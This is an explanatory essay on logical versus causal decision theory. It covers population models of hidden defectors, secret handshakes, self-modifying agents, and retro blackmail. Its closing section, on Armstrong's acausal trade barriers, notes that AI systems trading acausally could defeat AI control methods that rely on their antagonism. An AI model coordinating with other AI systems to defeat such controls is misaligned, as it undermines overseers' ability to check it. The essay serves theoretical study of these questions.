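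That seems right, but it creates a difficulty for LDT. If a slight difference in the algorithm breaks the link between two agents' choices, then LDT agents can rarely count on each other, since few of them will run identical code. If the link survives slight differences, as supporters of LDT generally hope, then LDT-Prime must be quite different from the rest to expect to gain by defecting. On these payoffs, it must think that its choice matches theirs less than 75 per cent of the time. The advantage also disappears if many agents each see themselves as an exception. A hundred such agents will all defect and get 99 each.

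The second answer is that the tournament is unfair to LDT. Strictly speaking, the two kinds of agent face different opponents, since the CDT agent meets 99 LDT agents and each LDT agent meets only 98. Yudkowsky removes this difference by letting a single entrant face 98 LDT agents. A CDT entrant then gets 294 and an LDT entrant gets 196. An LDT agent would still object that the 98 opponents mirror its choice but don't mirror a CDT agent's. Yudkowsky compares this to finding a $20 bill in the street when Omega, a perfect predictor used in thought experiments, bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick the bill up. The LDT agent leaves the bill, while the CDT agent takes it and says that anyone walking past could have done the same.

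Two-boxers give a similar reply when one-boxers ask why they aren't rich, but here the LDT agent is the poorer one, and it replies that it never had the richer agent's options. The cases differ because Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxers of every kind, whereas no choice that the LDT agents' shared algorithm could make would get them 297 each; one of them would have to be running a different algorithm.

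Supporters of LDT had claimed that it loses nothing compared with CDT, because LDT agents end up rich on all the problems that are fair by CDT's standards and on others too. Yudkowsky concedes that the orphanage example, taken at face value, technically refutes this. He also grants that the tournament looks like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could earn more. This second concession matters most for whether CDT agents can survive, because the tournament needs only a mixed population whose members can't tell each other apart, whereas Omega has to penalise LDT agents deliberately.

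### How a hidden minority spreads

Suppose a fraction p of a large population follows LDT and the rest follow CDT. Agents meet at random, play once, and have no way of telling which kind of partner they have. If the LDT agents cooperate, each gets 2 from an LDT partner and 0 from a CDT partner, which averages 2p. If they all defect, each gets 1. They therefore cooperate only if p is greater than one half. (Randomising doesn't help. If each cooperates with probability s, the average is 1 + s(2p − 1), so s should be either 1 or 0.)

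While the LDT agents cooperate, a CDT agent gets 3 from an LDT partner and 1 from a CDT partner, for an average of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. This is 1 more than an LDT agent gets, whatever p is.

Now suppose that agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and that offspring follow their parents' decision theory. If 1 per cent of the population starts out following CDT, the LDT share is still 95 per cent after four generations, but it falls to 53 per cent after ten and 36 per cent after eleven. At that point the LDT agents stop cooperating, everyone gets a payoff of 1, and the shares stop changing.

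So hidden CDT agents end the cooperation without driving LDT agents out, whereas they would have displaced naive cooperators completely. (This assumes that each LDT agent wants only the best payoff from the present encounter. Whether LDT agents should defect sooner, to discourage agents from following CDT, is a question about deterrence.)

### How good recognition has to be

LDT agents can do better if they can examine their partners. Let q be the probability that an LDT agent spots a CDT partner. The LDT agent defects if it spots one and cooperates otherwise. Assume for now that it never mistakes an LDT partner for a CDT agent. The average payoffs are then as follows.

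| | LDT partner | CDT partner |
|---|---|---|
| **LDT agent gets** | 2 | q |
| **CDT agent gets** | 3 − 2q | 1 |

An LDT agent facing a CDT agent gets 1 if it spots its partner and 0 if it doesn't, which averages q. From the other side, the CDT agent gets 1 if its partner spots it and 3 if not, and q + 3(1 − q) is 3 − 2q. Weighting each column by how often agents meet that kind of partner gives:

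LDT: 2p + q(1 − p)

CDT: p(3 − 2q) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p − 2pq

The LDT average is at least as high as the CDT average when q + pq ≥ 1, or

q ≥ 1/(1 + p)

If nearly everyone follows LDT (p is close to 1), LDT agents must spot about half of the CDT agents they meet to do as well as them. Almost all encounters are then with LDT agents, from whom an LDT agent gets 2. A CDT agent gets 1 from them if they spot it and 3 if they don't, which also averages 2 when the chances are even. If only a quarter of the population follows LDT (p is 0.25), LDT agents must spot 80 per cent. Three quarters of their encounters are now with CDT agents, and each time they fail to recognise one they get 0, where a CDT agent would have gotten 1. They also meet fewer LDT partners who could help them make up the loss.

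LDT agents that recognise only some CDT agents can gain from cooperating and still do worse than the CDT agents. With p at 0.25, LDT agents that spot fewer than two thirds of CDT agents are better off defecting against everyone, so all agents get 1. If they spot 70 per cent, they do better by cooperating with everyone they don't identify as CDT. They then get 1.025 on average, while the CDT agents get 1.15. At 90 per cent, the LDT agents get 1.175 and the CDT agents 1.05.

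The next table gives these limits for several values of q. The last column comes from comparing 2p + q(1 − p) with 1, the payoff LDT agents get by defecting against everyone.

| Chance of spotting a CDT agent | LDT agents earn more than CDT agents if their share is above | LDT agents stop cooperating if their share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 33% |
| 60% | 67% | 29% |
| 70% | 43% | 23% |
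| 80% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 11% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, where recognition is 80 per cent, the tipping point is an LDT share of 25 per cent. LDT agents can drive out CDT agents whether the CDT agents are a few invaders or 70 per cent of the population. If the LDT share is 20 per cent, CDT agents spread until cooperation stops. Either kind of agent can therefore persist under the same conditions, depending on the starting shares. A few LDT agents that arrive among CDT agents earn 1 like everyone else, so chance could raise their share to 17 per cent, but between 17 and 25 per cent selection reduces it.

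False alarms raise the share of CDT agents that LDT agents must spot. They matter because an agent can spot every CDT partner by suspecting everybody. If LDT agents wrongly suspect each other with probability a, an LDT agent averages 2 − a with an LDT partner, and the threshold rises to q ≥ (1 + ap)/(1 + p). When p is close to 1 and a is 0.2, LDT agents must spot 60 per cent of CDT agents, up from 50 per cent with no false alarms. A test that flags both kinds at the same rate meets the condition only if it flags everyone, and then nobody cooperates.

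### Translucent agents and visible feelings

Philosophers and economists studied much the same problem before LDT existed. David Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from rational self-interest, called an agent transparent if others can see all of its intentions. Nobody thinks people are transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we often predict one another well enough to count as at least "translucent". Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public.

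Gauthier recommended constrained maximisation, which means cooperating if the other player would cooperate in return, and defecting otherwise. His case for it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) depends on two probabilities: that two constrained maximisers manage to cooperate, and that a constrained maximiser is exploited by someone who isn't one. In the model above without false alarms, the first is 1 and the second is 1 − q. The threshold is then met when the first is at least 1 + 1/p times the second. When almost everyone is a constrained maximiser, the first must be at least twice as large.

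The benefit of a visible disposition is causal, like the benefit of submitting FairBot, so Gauthier's agents don't need to believe in logical correlation. However, one objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that there is no obvious reason to expect a player to act on a visible intention once the player can gain by ignoring it. So the disposition has to be one the agent can't drop at the last moment, just as a program can't drop its code.

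The economist Robert Frank thought that people's emotions help others recognise whom to trust. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating is a better partner than someone who wouldn't, and feelings often show in ways that are hard to fake. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lists Frank's 1987 work among the early sources of what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, agents act on their preferences but reproduce according to their material payoffs, so a taste for fairness can spread if other agents respond well to it.

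Checking a partner usually takes effort, and this alone can allow a few defectors to survive. Suppose that an LDT agent can identify its partner with certainty at a loss of 0.1 from its payoff. It then averages 1 + p − 0.1, compared with 2p if it cooperates with everyone without checking. Checking is worthwhile only while p, the LDT share, is below 0.9. If the share rises above 90 per cent, LDT agents stop checking, so CDT agents get 3 from nearly every encounter and multiply. If it falls below 90 per cent, LDT agents check again and CDT agents get 1. The population therefore stays around 90 per cent LDT, and the remaining CDT agents persist with the same average payoff as the LDT agents.

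Results from the indirect evolutionary approach agree with the recognition model at both extremes. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that when agents meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, evolution favors those that care only about their own payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such agents all defect if they don't consider logical correlation. When preferences are visible, unselfish agents can do better because others play differently against them. Selection acts on what agents do, so hidden LDT agents that cooperate are as easy to exploit as hidden altruists, even if they are just as selfish as CDT agents.

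*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* identifies two gaps in the earlier models. First, the models assume that agents always respond optimally to their beliefs about the other player, which excludes agents committed to a fixed action regardless of their beliefs. If such agents are allowed, agents that care about others' payoffs are no longer the only evolutionarily stable kind. Second, the models restrict the preferences agents can have, which excludes a well-known type of invader, the secret handshake.

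### Secret handshakes and their imitators

The economist Arthur Robson described this invader in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). In a population where everyone defects and gets 1, a few mutants appear that give a costless signal, cooperate with anyone else who gives it, and defect against everyone who doesn't. They also get 1 from the residents but get 2 from each other, so they spread and take over.

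Robson's main result is about games with several stable outcomes, some better than others. In these games, the handshake can permanently move a population to a better outcome. The prisoner's dilemma has only one stable outcome, defection. Once every agent gives the signal and cooperates, a mutant can give the signal and defect. It gets a payoff of 3 from each cooperator, so defectors replace the cooperators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Robson concluded that signalling only delays universal defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

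The deceiver behaves just as a hidden CDT agent does among LDT agents. In the model above, the signal at first makes q equal to 1, and imitation lowers it to 0.

Later work by Santos and colleagues, which the encyclopedia also reports, found that defection need not be permanent. If a second signal is available, mutants can use it as a new handshake and replace the deceivers, until defectors imitate that signal too. By then the defectors using the first signal may have died out, so cooperators can return to it. The population cycles between cooperation and defection, and the time spent in each depends on the payoffs and the number of signals. With many signals and slow mutation, finite populations spend most of their time cooperating, though no particular group of cooperators lasts.

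CDT agents may get better at passing as LDT agents faster than LDT agents get better at detecting them. Suppose 95 per cent of a population follows LDT. By the formulas above, a CDT agent that reduces its chance of discovery by ten percentage points gains 0.19 per encounter, because nearly all its partners are LDT agents. An LDT agent that improves its detection by ten points gains only 0.005, because it rarely meets a CDT agent. Selection for hiding is therefore 38 times stronger than selection for detection. The gap narrows as CDT agents become more common, and selection for detection becomes the stronger of the two once they make up over two thirds of the population, but LDT agents may have stopped cooperating by then.

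How far mimicry can go depends on what the cooperators check. A signal like Robson's has no connection with behaviour, so a defector can send it without cooperating. A program can pass FairBot's test only by actually cooperating. A CDT agent that imitates FairBot well enough to convince another FairBot therefore cooperates in that encounter, and the other FairBot has no reason to object. Mimicry thus undermines recognition based on signals much more easily than recognition based on behaviour, as long as agents can verify that the code they read is the code that will run. Without that verification, an agent could display one program and run another, or alter its code after the inspection.

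### Strategies that win every match and die out

A 2012 result about repeated games seems at first to show that exploiters can do well without hiding. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described "zero-determinant" strategies for a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat indefinitely. A player using such a strategy chooses each move with a probability that depends on what both players did in the previous round. With the right probabilities, that player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does.

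Most of this literature uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 where the table earlier has 3, 2, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, a zero-determinant strategy can fix the opponent's average at any value between 1 and 3. It can also extort the opponent. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the extortioner earns two points above 1 for every point the opponent earns above 1. The opponent does best by cooperating in every round, which earns it 2.25 and the extortioner 3.5. Press and Dyson concluded that such a strategy would dominate any opponent that evolves to maximise its own payoff.

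Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested whether these strategies would survive in a population. They matched one that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2 with Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant player outscores Pavlov in these matches, by about 2.45 to 2. But it also holds its own copies to 2, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. Pavlov therefore does as well as the zero-determinant strategy against zero-determinant players, and better against Pavlov players. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov drove the other strategy to extinction even when Pavlov players started as only a tenth of the population. Simulations with 1,024 agents, started from two different mixtures, followed much the same course.

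Extortioners do even worse among themselves. They never cooperate after both players have defected, so two of them end up with 1 each. A more recent review in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* also reports that zero-determinant strategies don't dominate evolving populations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by Hilbe and colleagues in which very small evolving populations spent a good deal of time near extortionate strategies, while those with more than ten members spent practically none.

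Adami and Hintze then gave the zero-determinant players a tag so that they could recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. Against players who always defect, this makes them stable, and they take over if they start with more than 20 per cent of the population. If their rivals can also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, while defecting against the tagged players, that threshold rises to 9/13, or about 69 per cent. Much of the benefit of recognition therefore came from being the only ones to have it. Adami and Hintze expect this benefit to be short-lived, because rivals can evolve to imitate the tag. The tagged players would then need a new one, leading to an arms race like the one between parasites and their hosts.

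Hidden CDT agents need not die out in the same way. Zero-determinant players lose to Pavlov because Pavlov players get 3 from each other, more than a zero-determinant player can get from them. In a one-shot game, a hidden CDT agent gets 3 from a cooperator, while cooperators get only 2 from each other. Pavlov can respond to what its partner did in the last round, but an LDT agent that meets a stranger once has no last round to respond to. Repetition therefore gives cooperators a way to recognise a partner who keeps defecting.

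### Leaving, choosing partners, and being unable to exclude anyone

Cooperators who can't identify defectors may still be able to avoid playing. Suppose every agent can turn down an encounter and get 1.5, which is more than mutual defection pays and less than mutual cooperation. If p is the LDT agents' share of the population, they get an average of 2p by playing and cooperating, so they withdraw once their share falls below 75 per cent. The CDT agents can then play only one another, for an average of 1, so they withdraw too. Everyone gets 1.5, compared with 1 if leaving were impossible. Being able to leave protects the LDT agents from the worst result, but it also makes cooperation end sooner.

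In experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, people who intended to cooperate did better when they could decline to play, and people who intended to defect generally did worse. The cooperators were no better than the defectors at judging character. People tended to assume that others were like themselves, so cooperators expected cooperation and joined in, while defectors expected to meet defectors and stayed away. A well-informed CDT agent probably wouldn't stay away, because it would know that most of its potential partners cooperate.

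Choosing particular partners is more effective. Brian Skyrms studied populations in which agents start with random partners and then return to those who gave them good payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both cooperators and defectors learn to seek out cooperators. Suppose the population is evenly split and each agent picks one partner per round. A cooperator gets 2 from the partner it picks. On average, one cooperator and one defector also pick it, which adds 2 and 0, for a total of 4. A defector gets 3 from the cooperator it picks and nothing more, because nobody picks it. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete without this kind of sorting, because preferences affect whom agents pair up with as well as how they play. But sorting requires agents to know something about each other, from experience or otherwise, and strangers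 who meet once in Wei Dai's population don't.

Even perfect recognition may not be enough if agents can't exclude free-riders from the benefits of cooperation. For example, in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, agents drawn at random from a large population read each other's source code and privately choose whether to cooperate. Defecting gives an agent 2 children, while cooperating gives 3 to each of the other two players and none to the agent itself. Each agent wants as many children as possible and doesn't care about its grandchildren or about others who share its decision theory.

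Three TDT agents cooperate and get 6 children each, where defection would have given them 2. A lone TDT agent facing two DefectBots defects, so all three get 2. The important case has two TDT agents and one DefectBot, which here stands in for a CDT agent. The TDT agents cooperate because each then gets 3 from the other, instead of 2 from defecting. They know the third agent is a DefectBot, but they can't help each other without helping it too, so it gets 3 from each of them plus 2 from defecting, for a total of 8.

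If a fraction x of the population follows TDT, a TDT agent averages 2 + 2x + 2x² children and a DefectBot averages 2 + 6x². TDT agents do better when x is below one half and DefectBots do better when it is above, so the population settles at equal numbers, with both types averaging 3.5 children. Without DefectBots, TDT agents would average 6. Other payoffs can make the split much more uneven. If defecting gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201, DefectBots end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1.

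A cruder program, CliqueBot, does better than either. It cooperates only if both of the other players are also CliqueBots. Two CliqueBots that meet a DefectBot therefore defect, which leaves each of them with 1 fewer child than if both had cooperated, and the DefectBot with 6 fewer. CliqueBots always do better than DefectBots, because they also defect against outsiders but get 6 children each when they meet two of their own kind. They also do better than TDT agents when only those two kinds are present, partly by free-riding on pairs of TDT agents as DefectBots do. In a population with all three kinds, CliqueBots eventually displace the other two.

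One defence of the TDT agents is that they achieved their goal, which was to have as many children as possible from the current game. Cooperating with one other TDT agent gave each of them 3 children instead of 2. A TDT agent that also cared about its later descendants would have a reason to stop helping DefectBots, and would act much like a CliqueBot. It could even do slightly better, because in a group with another TDT agent and a CooperateBot it could keep cooperating and have 6 children, while a CliqueBot in the same position defects and has 5.

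## Does an agent that ignores acausal deals stay that way when it can rewrite itself?

The CDT agents in these populations keep the decision procedure they started with. An agent that can edit its own code might not, because CDT sometimes recommends switching to a different procedure. Whether it does depends on when other agents make their predictions and what they base them on.

### Before and after the prediction

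Suppose a CDT agent learns at 7:00 that it will face Newcomb's problem at 8:00, and that a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy will read its code at 7:30. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes at 8:00, because their contents will be fixed by then. It then has only a 1 per cent chance of finding $1 million in the opaque box, so its expected winnings are $10,000 plus the visible $1,000, or $11,000. If it rewrites itself at 7:00 to take only the opaque box, the predictor will read the new code, which raises the chance of the million to 99 per cent and the expected winnings to $990,000.

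The rewrite is therefore worth $979,000 to the agent. The whole gain is causal, because the new code changes what the predictor reads, which changes what she puts in the box. Yudkowsky compares this to an irrevocable resolution, the kind that would let people stick to their diets, and points out that every decision theory recommends making one here.

Now suppose the predictor read the code at 6:30. At 7:00 the opaque box is already full or empty. The agent reasons that rewriting itself can't change what is in the box and would lose $1,000, so it doesn't. This is true even if it knows that the predictor could foresee at 6:30 what it would do at 7:00. She would have filled the box if she had foreseen a rewrite, but the agent treats her forecast as something it can no longer affect.

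A CDT agent can therefore end up working against itself. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an example in which the agent prepares for Newcomb's problem by paying an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it takes the second box. This would be worth $100 to the agent, or even $100,000. But once the boxes are filled, the same agent will pay $100 to have the assistant removed. Rewriting its code has the same purpose as hiring the assistant, but the agent can't undo the rewrite later if the new code doesn't allow it.

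*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) gives a version with the prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent can edit itself at time 1, somebody copies it at time 2, both copies can edit themselves at time 3, and they play each other at time 4. At time 1, the agent edits itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the edit and each will get 2 points instead of 1. If it doesn't make the edit then, neither copy makes it at time 3, because each thinks the other's decision is independent of its own and so expects to lose a point by cooperating, whatever the other does.

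The agent wants the same thing at both times, but as events move into its past, it thinks its choice can affect fewer facts. Rewriting itself at time 1 stops this from changing its later behaviour.

### What the rewritten agent still ignores

Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t becomes Son-of-CDT, which from then on does whatever would have been best according to a causal calculation made at time t. Arbital's *Son of CDT* applies this to Newcomb's problem, where Omega is the predictor. Son-of-CDT takes one box if Omega examines the new code, but takes both if Omega examined only the old CDT code and worked out which successor it would write. Any agents that Son-of-CDT builds later also use t as the cut-off. The usual summary is that Son-of-CDT follows LDT for correlations that arise from the rewrite and CDT for older ones.

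Son-of-CDT's choice depends more on which version of the code a prediction is based on than on when the prediction is made. If the agent rewrites itself at 7:00 and Omega makes a prediction at 9:00 from a 6:30 snapshot of the code, Son-of-CDT takes both boxes because the rewrite did not affect the snapshot. If another predictor makes an equally accurate prediction at 9:00 from the new code, Son-of-CDT takes one box.

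The same reasoning applies to distant agents. Suppose two CDT agents with identical code are in separate rooms, and each can rewrite itself before they play the prisoner's dilemma. Neither rewrite affects what happens in the other room, so each agent writes a successor that defects. Rewriting itself helps a CDT agent benefit from deals with agents that will read its new code, but not from deals with agents that the code will never affect. Deals of the second kind are the clearest cases of acausal deals.

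A CDT agent would include the exception for old predictions because, by its own calculation, the exception gains $1,000 whenever a predictor has read the old code, and loses nothing. Some people doubt this. They argue that an agent that wants as much money as possible should hand control to a full LDT successor, because that successor would win the million even from such a predictor. But their argument assumes that the old forecast depends on which successor the agent chooses, and the agent doesn't believe that.

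The objection does work if the agent can't write the exception. Suppose it must choose between staying as it is and adopting LDT with no exceptions. By its current reckoning, full LDT loses $1,000 on each problem based on an old prediction and gains $979,000 on each one based on a new prediction. It will adopt full LDT unless it expects more than 979 old predictions for every new one. The usual description of Son-of-CDT therefore assumes that the agent can edit its own code very precisely.

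It also assumes that other agents reward behaviour, whatever reasoning produced it. Arbital describes a hypothetical being called Upsilon, who fills the opaque box only for agents that decide by choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A CDT agent that expected to meet many Upsilons would turn itself into an alphabetical agent. So "Son-of-CDT" means whatever a CDT agent would choose to become in its circumstances, and the usual summary describes the result in one kind of environment. Even for that environment, nobody can write the program out in full, because the LDT part depends on the unsolved problem of how to reason about what would happen if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give.

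Real agents also might not start from CDT. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on DiGiovanni's post, suggests that a system that adopts a decision theory probably had no definite view about CDT beforehand. Its first clear position might be some descendant of FDT, in which case it would have no earlier CDT self whose limits it could inherit.

If the agent did start with CDT, CDT's limits seem hard to escape. In the discussion under an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a commenter called Dweomite describes two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who commit now to one-boxing in case they ever meet Omega. They then extend the commitment to all similar problems and end up with something close to LDT, without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replies that Alice and Bob would still take both boxes if Omega had made its prediction before their conversation, even if Omega could have foreseen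 how the conversation would end. Dxu concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

### Blackmail with an old copy of the code

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show how much this could cost. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. An AI researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent $150 million each. Once he deploys it, the agent has a day to stop it by paying him $100 million. The researcher is honest and can perfectly predict what an agent will do if he has its code. He is also very averse to risk, so he deploys the virus only if he is sure that the agent will pay.

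Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he deploys the virus. A CDT agent that sees the danger early enough can easily avoid this by rewriting itself to refuse before the researcher gets its code. The researcher then sees from the code that the agent will refuse, and leaves it alone.

In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the agent knows this. Before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent has one chance to patch itself so that it would refuse to pay. But his decision depends on what he can work out from the original code, including whether the agent will use the patch. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

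| | Researcher deploys the virus | Researcher doesn't deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent installs the patch** | 150 | 0 |
| **Agent doesn't install it** | 100 | 0 |

A CDT agent compares the two rows. It can't affect the original code or what the researcher infers from it, so it assigns some fixed probability b to the virus being deployed. The patch then adds 50b to its expected loss and has no benefit, so the agent refuses it. The researcher foresees the refusal, deploys the virus and collects $100 million.

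Because the researcher predicts perfectly, two of the cells can't occur. If an agent's original code leads it to install the patch, the researcher predicts this and never deploys the virus, so the agent loses nothing. An agent that doesn't install the patch loses $100 million. The CDT agent gives weight to the impossible cell at the top left, where it installs the patch and the virus arrives anyway.

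The agent would even pay to avoid the patch. If it is certain that the virus is coming, it sees installing the patch as $50 million worse than not installing it, so Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the patch. It would then pay the researcher another $100 million, losing $149 million in total, whereas with the patch it would have lost nothing. It would pay less if it were less certain, for example up to $25 million if it thought the virus had a 50 per cent chance of arriving.

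If the researcher works from the original code, rewriting itself earlier doesn't help the agent, because it believes from the moment it first runs that it can't influence his inferences. Son-of-CDT inherits this belief, so it pays too. An agent that chose whole policies by their physical effects would refuse ordinary blackmail, but it would still pay in the retro version, because no policy it adopts now can physically affect the old code. Choosing policies this way also isn't enough to make an agent cooperate with its twin.

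The weakness is narrower than it may seem from the sums involved. If the researcher will also look at the agent's current code before acting, or if the agent can prove to him in time that it has installed the patch, the patch affects his decision, so a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to install it. A researcher who can't predict perfectly also has a good reason to check the current code. He gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't, so even if he doesn't mind risk, he should act only if he is more than 60 per cent sure of being paid. He may not be that sure if the agent has had years to change since he got its code.

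Still, someone who has an old copy and understands it well enough can exploit the agent, and no rewrite that the agent would choose will prevent this. (Supporters of LDT claim that Son-of-CDT can be exploited in ordinary bargaining as well.) Whoever writes the original code has to fix the problem. Soares and Fallenstein therefore warn designers of AI systems not to assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will correct a bad decision theory by itself.

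### Does selection favour the rewritten agent?

DiGiovanni holds that selection favours agents whose visible commitments influence others, and that agents can influence others this way without an acausal decision theory. His debate about this with the commenter interstice centred on a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100.

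Interstice argued that a CDT agent would commit to paying beforehand, or make a broader commitment if it didn't know which problems were coming. If it did neither, it would end up with fewer resources than an LDT agent. DiGiovanni replied that he meant an agent that had no chance to commit before Omega asked for the money. In that position, a CDT agent keeps its $100, while an LDT agent pays. He expects selection to work against LDT in such cases.

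This example supports DiGiovanni less than it seems to. Suppose Omega plays the game with thousands of unprepared agents and tosses a separate coin for each. About half of those who would pay receive $10,000 and the rest lose $100, so they average $4,950. Those who would refuse get nothing. Selection favours the payers, even though none of them made a commitment. But if Omega tosses one coin for the whole population and it lands heads, every payer loses $100 and selection favours refusing. In both cases, the result depends on whether enough agents with the same disposition are rewarded for it, regardless of whether any individual agent had time to commit.

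In a better example from DiGiovanni, an agent limits itself to fair demands in a negotiation where the other side can't observe the limit before making its own demand. If the other side's choice isn't linked to the agent's in some other way, nobody rewards the restraint in any possible outcome, and an agent that could safely have demanded more gets less than it could have.

He also discusses a bet proposed by Nate Soares. A market will offer, with equal probability, either a trade in which Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1 or the same trade with their roles reversed. They can't make side payments. If both would accept either trade, each expects to gain about $500,000. Soares argues that LDT agents will accept whichever trade comes up. A CDT agent on the losing side will refuse, because accepting costs it $1 and can't change what the other would have done.

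DiGiovanni answers that Bob can commit to the bet as a CDT agent if he knows about it in advance. If Bob learns about it only after the market has made its offer, LDT helps only if his reasoning and Alice's are so closely linked that his decision settles what she would have done. DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect such a link between two separate agents, even if both say they follow LDT. This seems right for strangers, but the link is much more plausible between copies or systems with nearly the same code.

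His critics, including the commenter Interstice, objected that an agent that makes all these commitments is no longer a CDT agent in practice. Chris Leong, another commenter, thought that if CDT agents often turn themselves into LDT agents, it is broadly accurate to say that other theories are outcompeting CDT. He added that the difference between LDT and Son-of-CDT is "typically just a technicality".

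DiGiovanni compares his position to a familiar one in ethics. Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best consequences, but they may follow strict rules, such as never lying, because following them has good consequences overall. It would be misleading to say they have given up consequentialism. Similarly, an agent that adopts all its commitments for causal reasons is still guided by CDT.

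This is partly a dispute about words. If we classify agents by how they choose at the moment of play, Leong is right that CDT agents disappear when they rewrite themselves. But calling the remaining difference a technicality goes too far, because that difference costs $100 million in retro blackmail and determines whether an agent cooperates with a distant twin. If an agent that ignores acausal deals has warning and can edit itself, it will stop ignoring the deals that depend on agents that will read it in the future, but it has no reason to stop ignoring the others.

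### Is an agent that would replace itself irrational?

A CDT agent would make itself a one-boxer, but this doesn't prove that CDT is mistaken or that one-boxing is rational. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) points out that with the right rewards, it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything. For example, if a powerful being paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, it could be rational to rewrite yourself to believe it, even though Paris would still be in France.

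Carlsmith allows that the argument might work if we count only rewrites whose benefits are robust, or only cases we consider fair. His own reason for rejecting CDT is that it recommends defecting against an exact copy. The argument for cooperating with a copy applies just as well after the copying as before, so it doesn't rely on what the agent would have wanted to commit to.

Others treat self-endorsement as a test of rationality in its own right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one stage of an agent as trusting a later stage if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later stage, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier stages trust later ones to keep those properties. The paper treats a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, and CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

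They then prove that one form of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.1, passes. An agent using it chooses a complete policy at the outset, without taking its observations into account. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that involves self-modification.
2. Replace each self-modifying act with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the code alone, and write the behaviour that the modification would have produced directly into the policy.
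3. The new policy behaves exactly as the old one did. If payoffs depend only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good.
4. So the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself.

Step 3 relies on a fairness assumption. Demski and colleagues say that any result of this kind needs one, because an environment could punish agents for staying the same. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise limit their claim about FDT to fair problems, where they believe it is reflectively stable. The theorem shows only that the agent has nothing to gain from a rewrite, so the agent may be indifferent to one rather than resist it.

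Even UDT's first version, UDT 1.0, can fail the test. It chooses one response at a time while treating its responses to other observations as uncertain. Suppose somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, this time telling it that this is the second try. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, pressing red has the higher expected value, so it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 passes, but only by assuming that such coordination problems don't arise, and they admit that the proof relies too heavily on this assumption.

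An agent can endorse its own decision theory even if the theory is bad. For example, an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will keep that procedure whenever keeping it comes first in the alphabet, however badly the procedure serves it. But whether agents of a given type endorse their decision theory does affect whether that type lasts. A CDT agent that can edit itself and expects to face good predictors is likely to stop being a CDT agent, whether or not it was rational to begin with.

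### Building an agent that doesn't want to trade

A designer who wanted an agent to keep ignoring acausal deals could change what it values instead of how it chooses. Stuart Armstrong describes a way to do this in *Acausal trade barriers*. Many of the AI control methods he was working on require AI systems to be antagonistic towards each other, and acausal trade between the systems could defeat those methods. Armstrong says he finds acausal trade confusing, so he works with a simplified case.

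Clippy values only paperclips, and Stapley values only staples. They can't affect each other, and they are identical apart from their locations and goals. Each can cooperate by making ten of the item the other values, or defect by making one of the item it values. Clippy gets ten paperclips if both cooperate and one if both defect. It would get eleven by defecting alone and none by cooperating alone, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents see that they will make the same choice, so they both cooperate.

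Armstrong now supposes that some event X, which is almost certain to happen, turns Clippy on. He replaces Clippy's goal p with

p′ = p − E(p|¬X)

The subtracted term is the number of paperclips to expect if X doesn't happen and Clippy never runs. Stapley gets a matching goal, s′.

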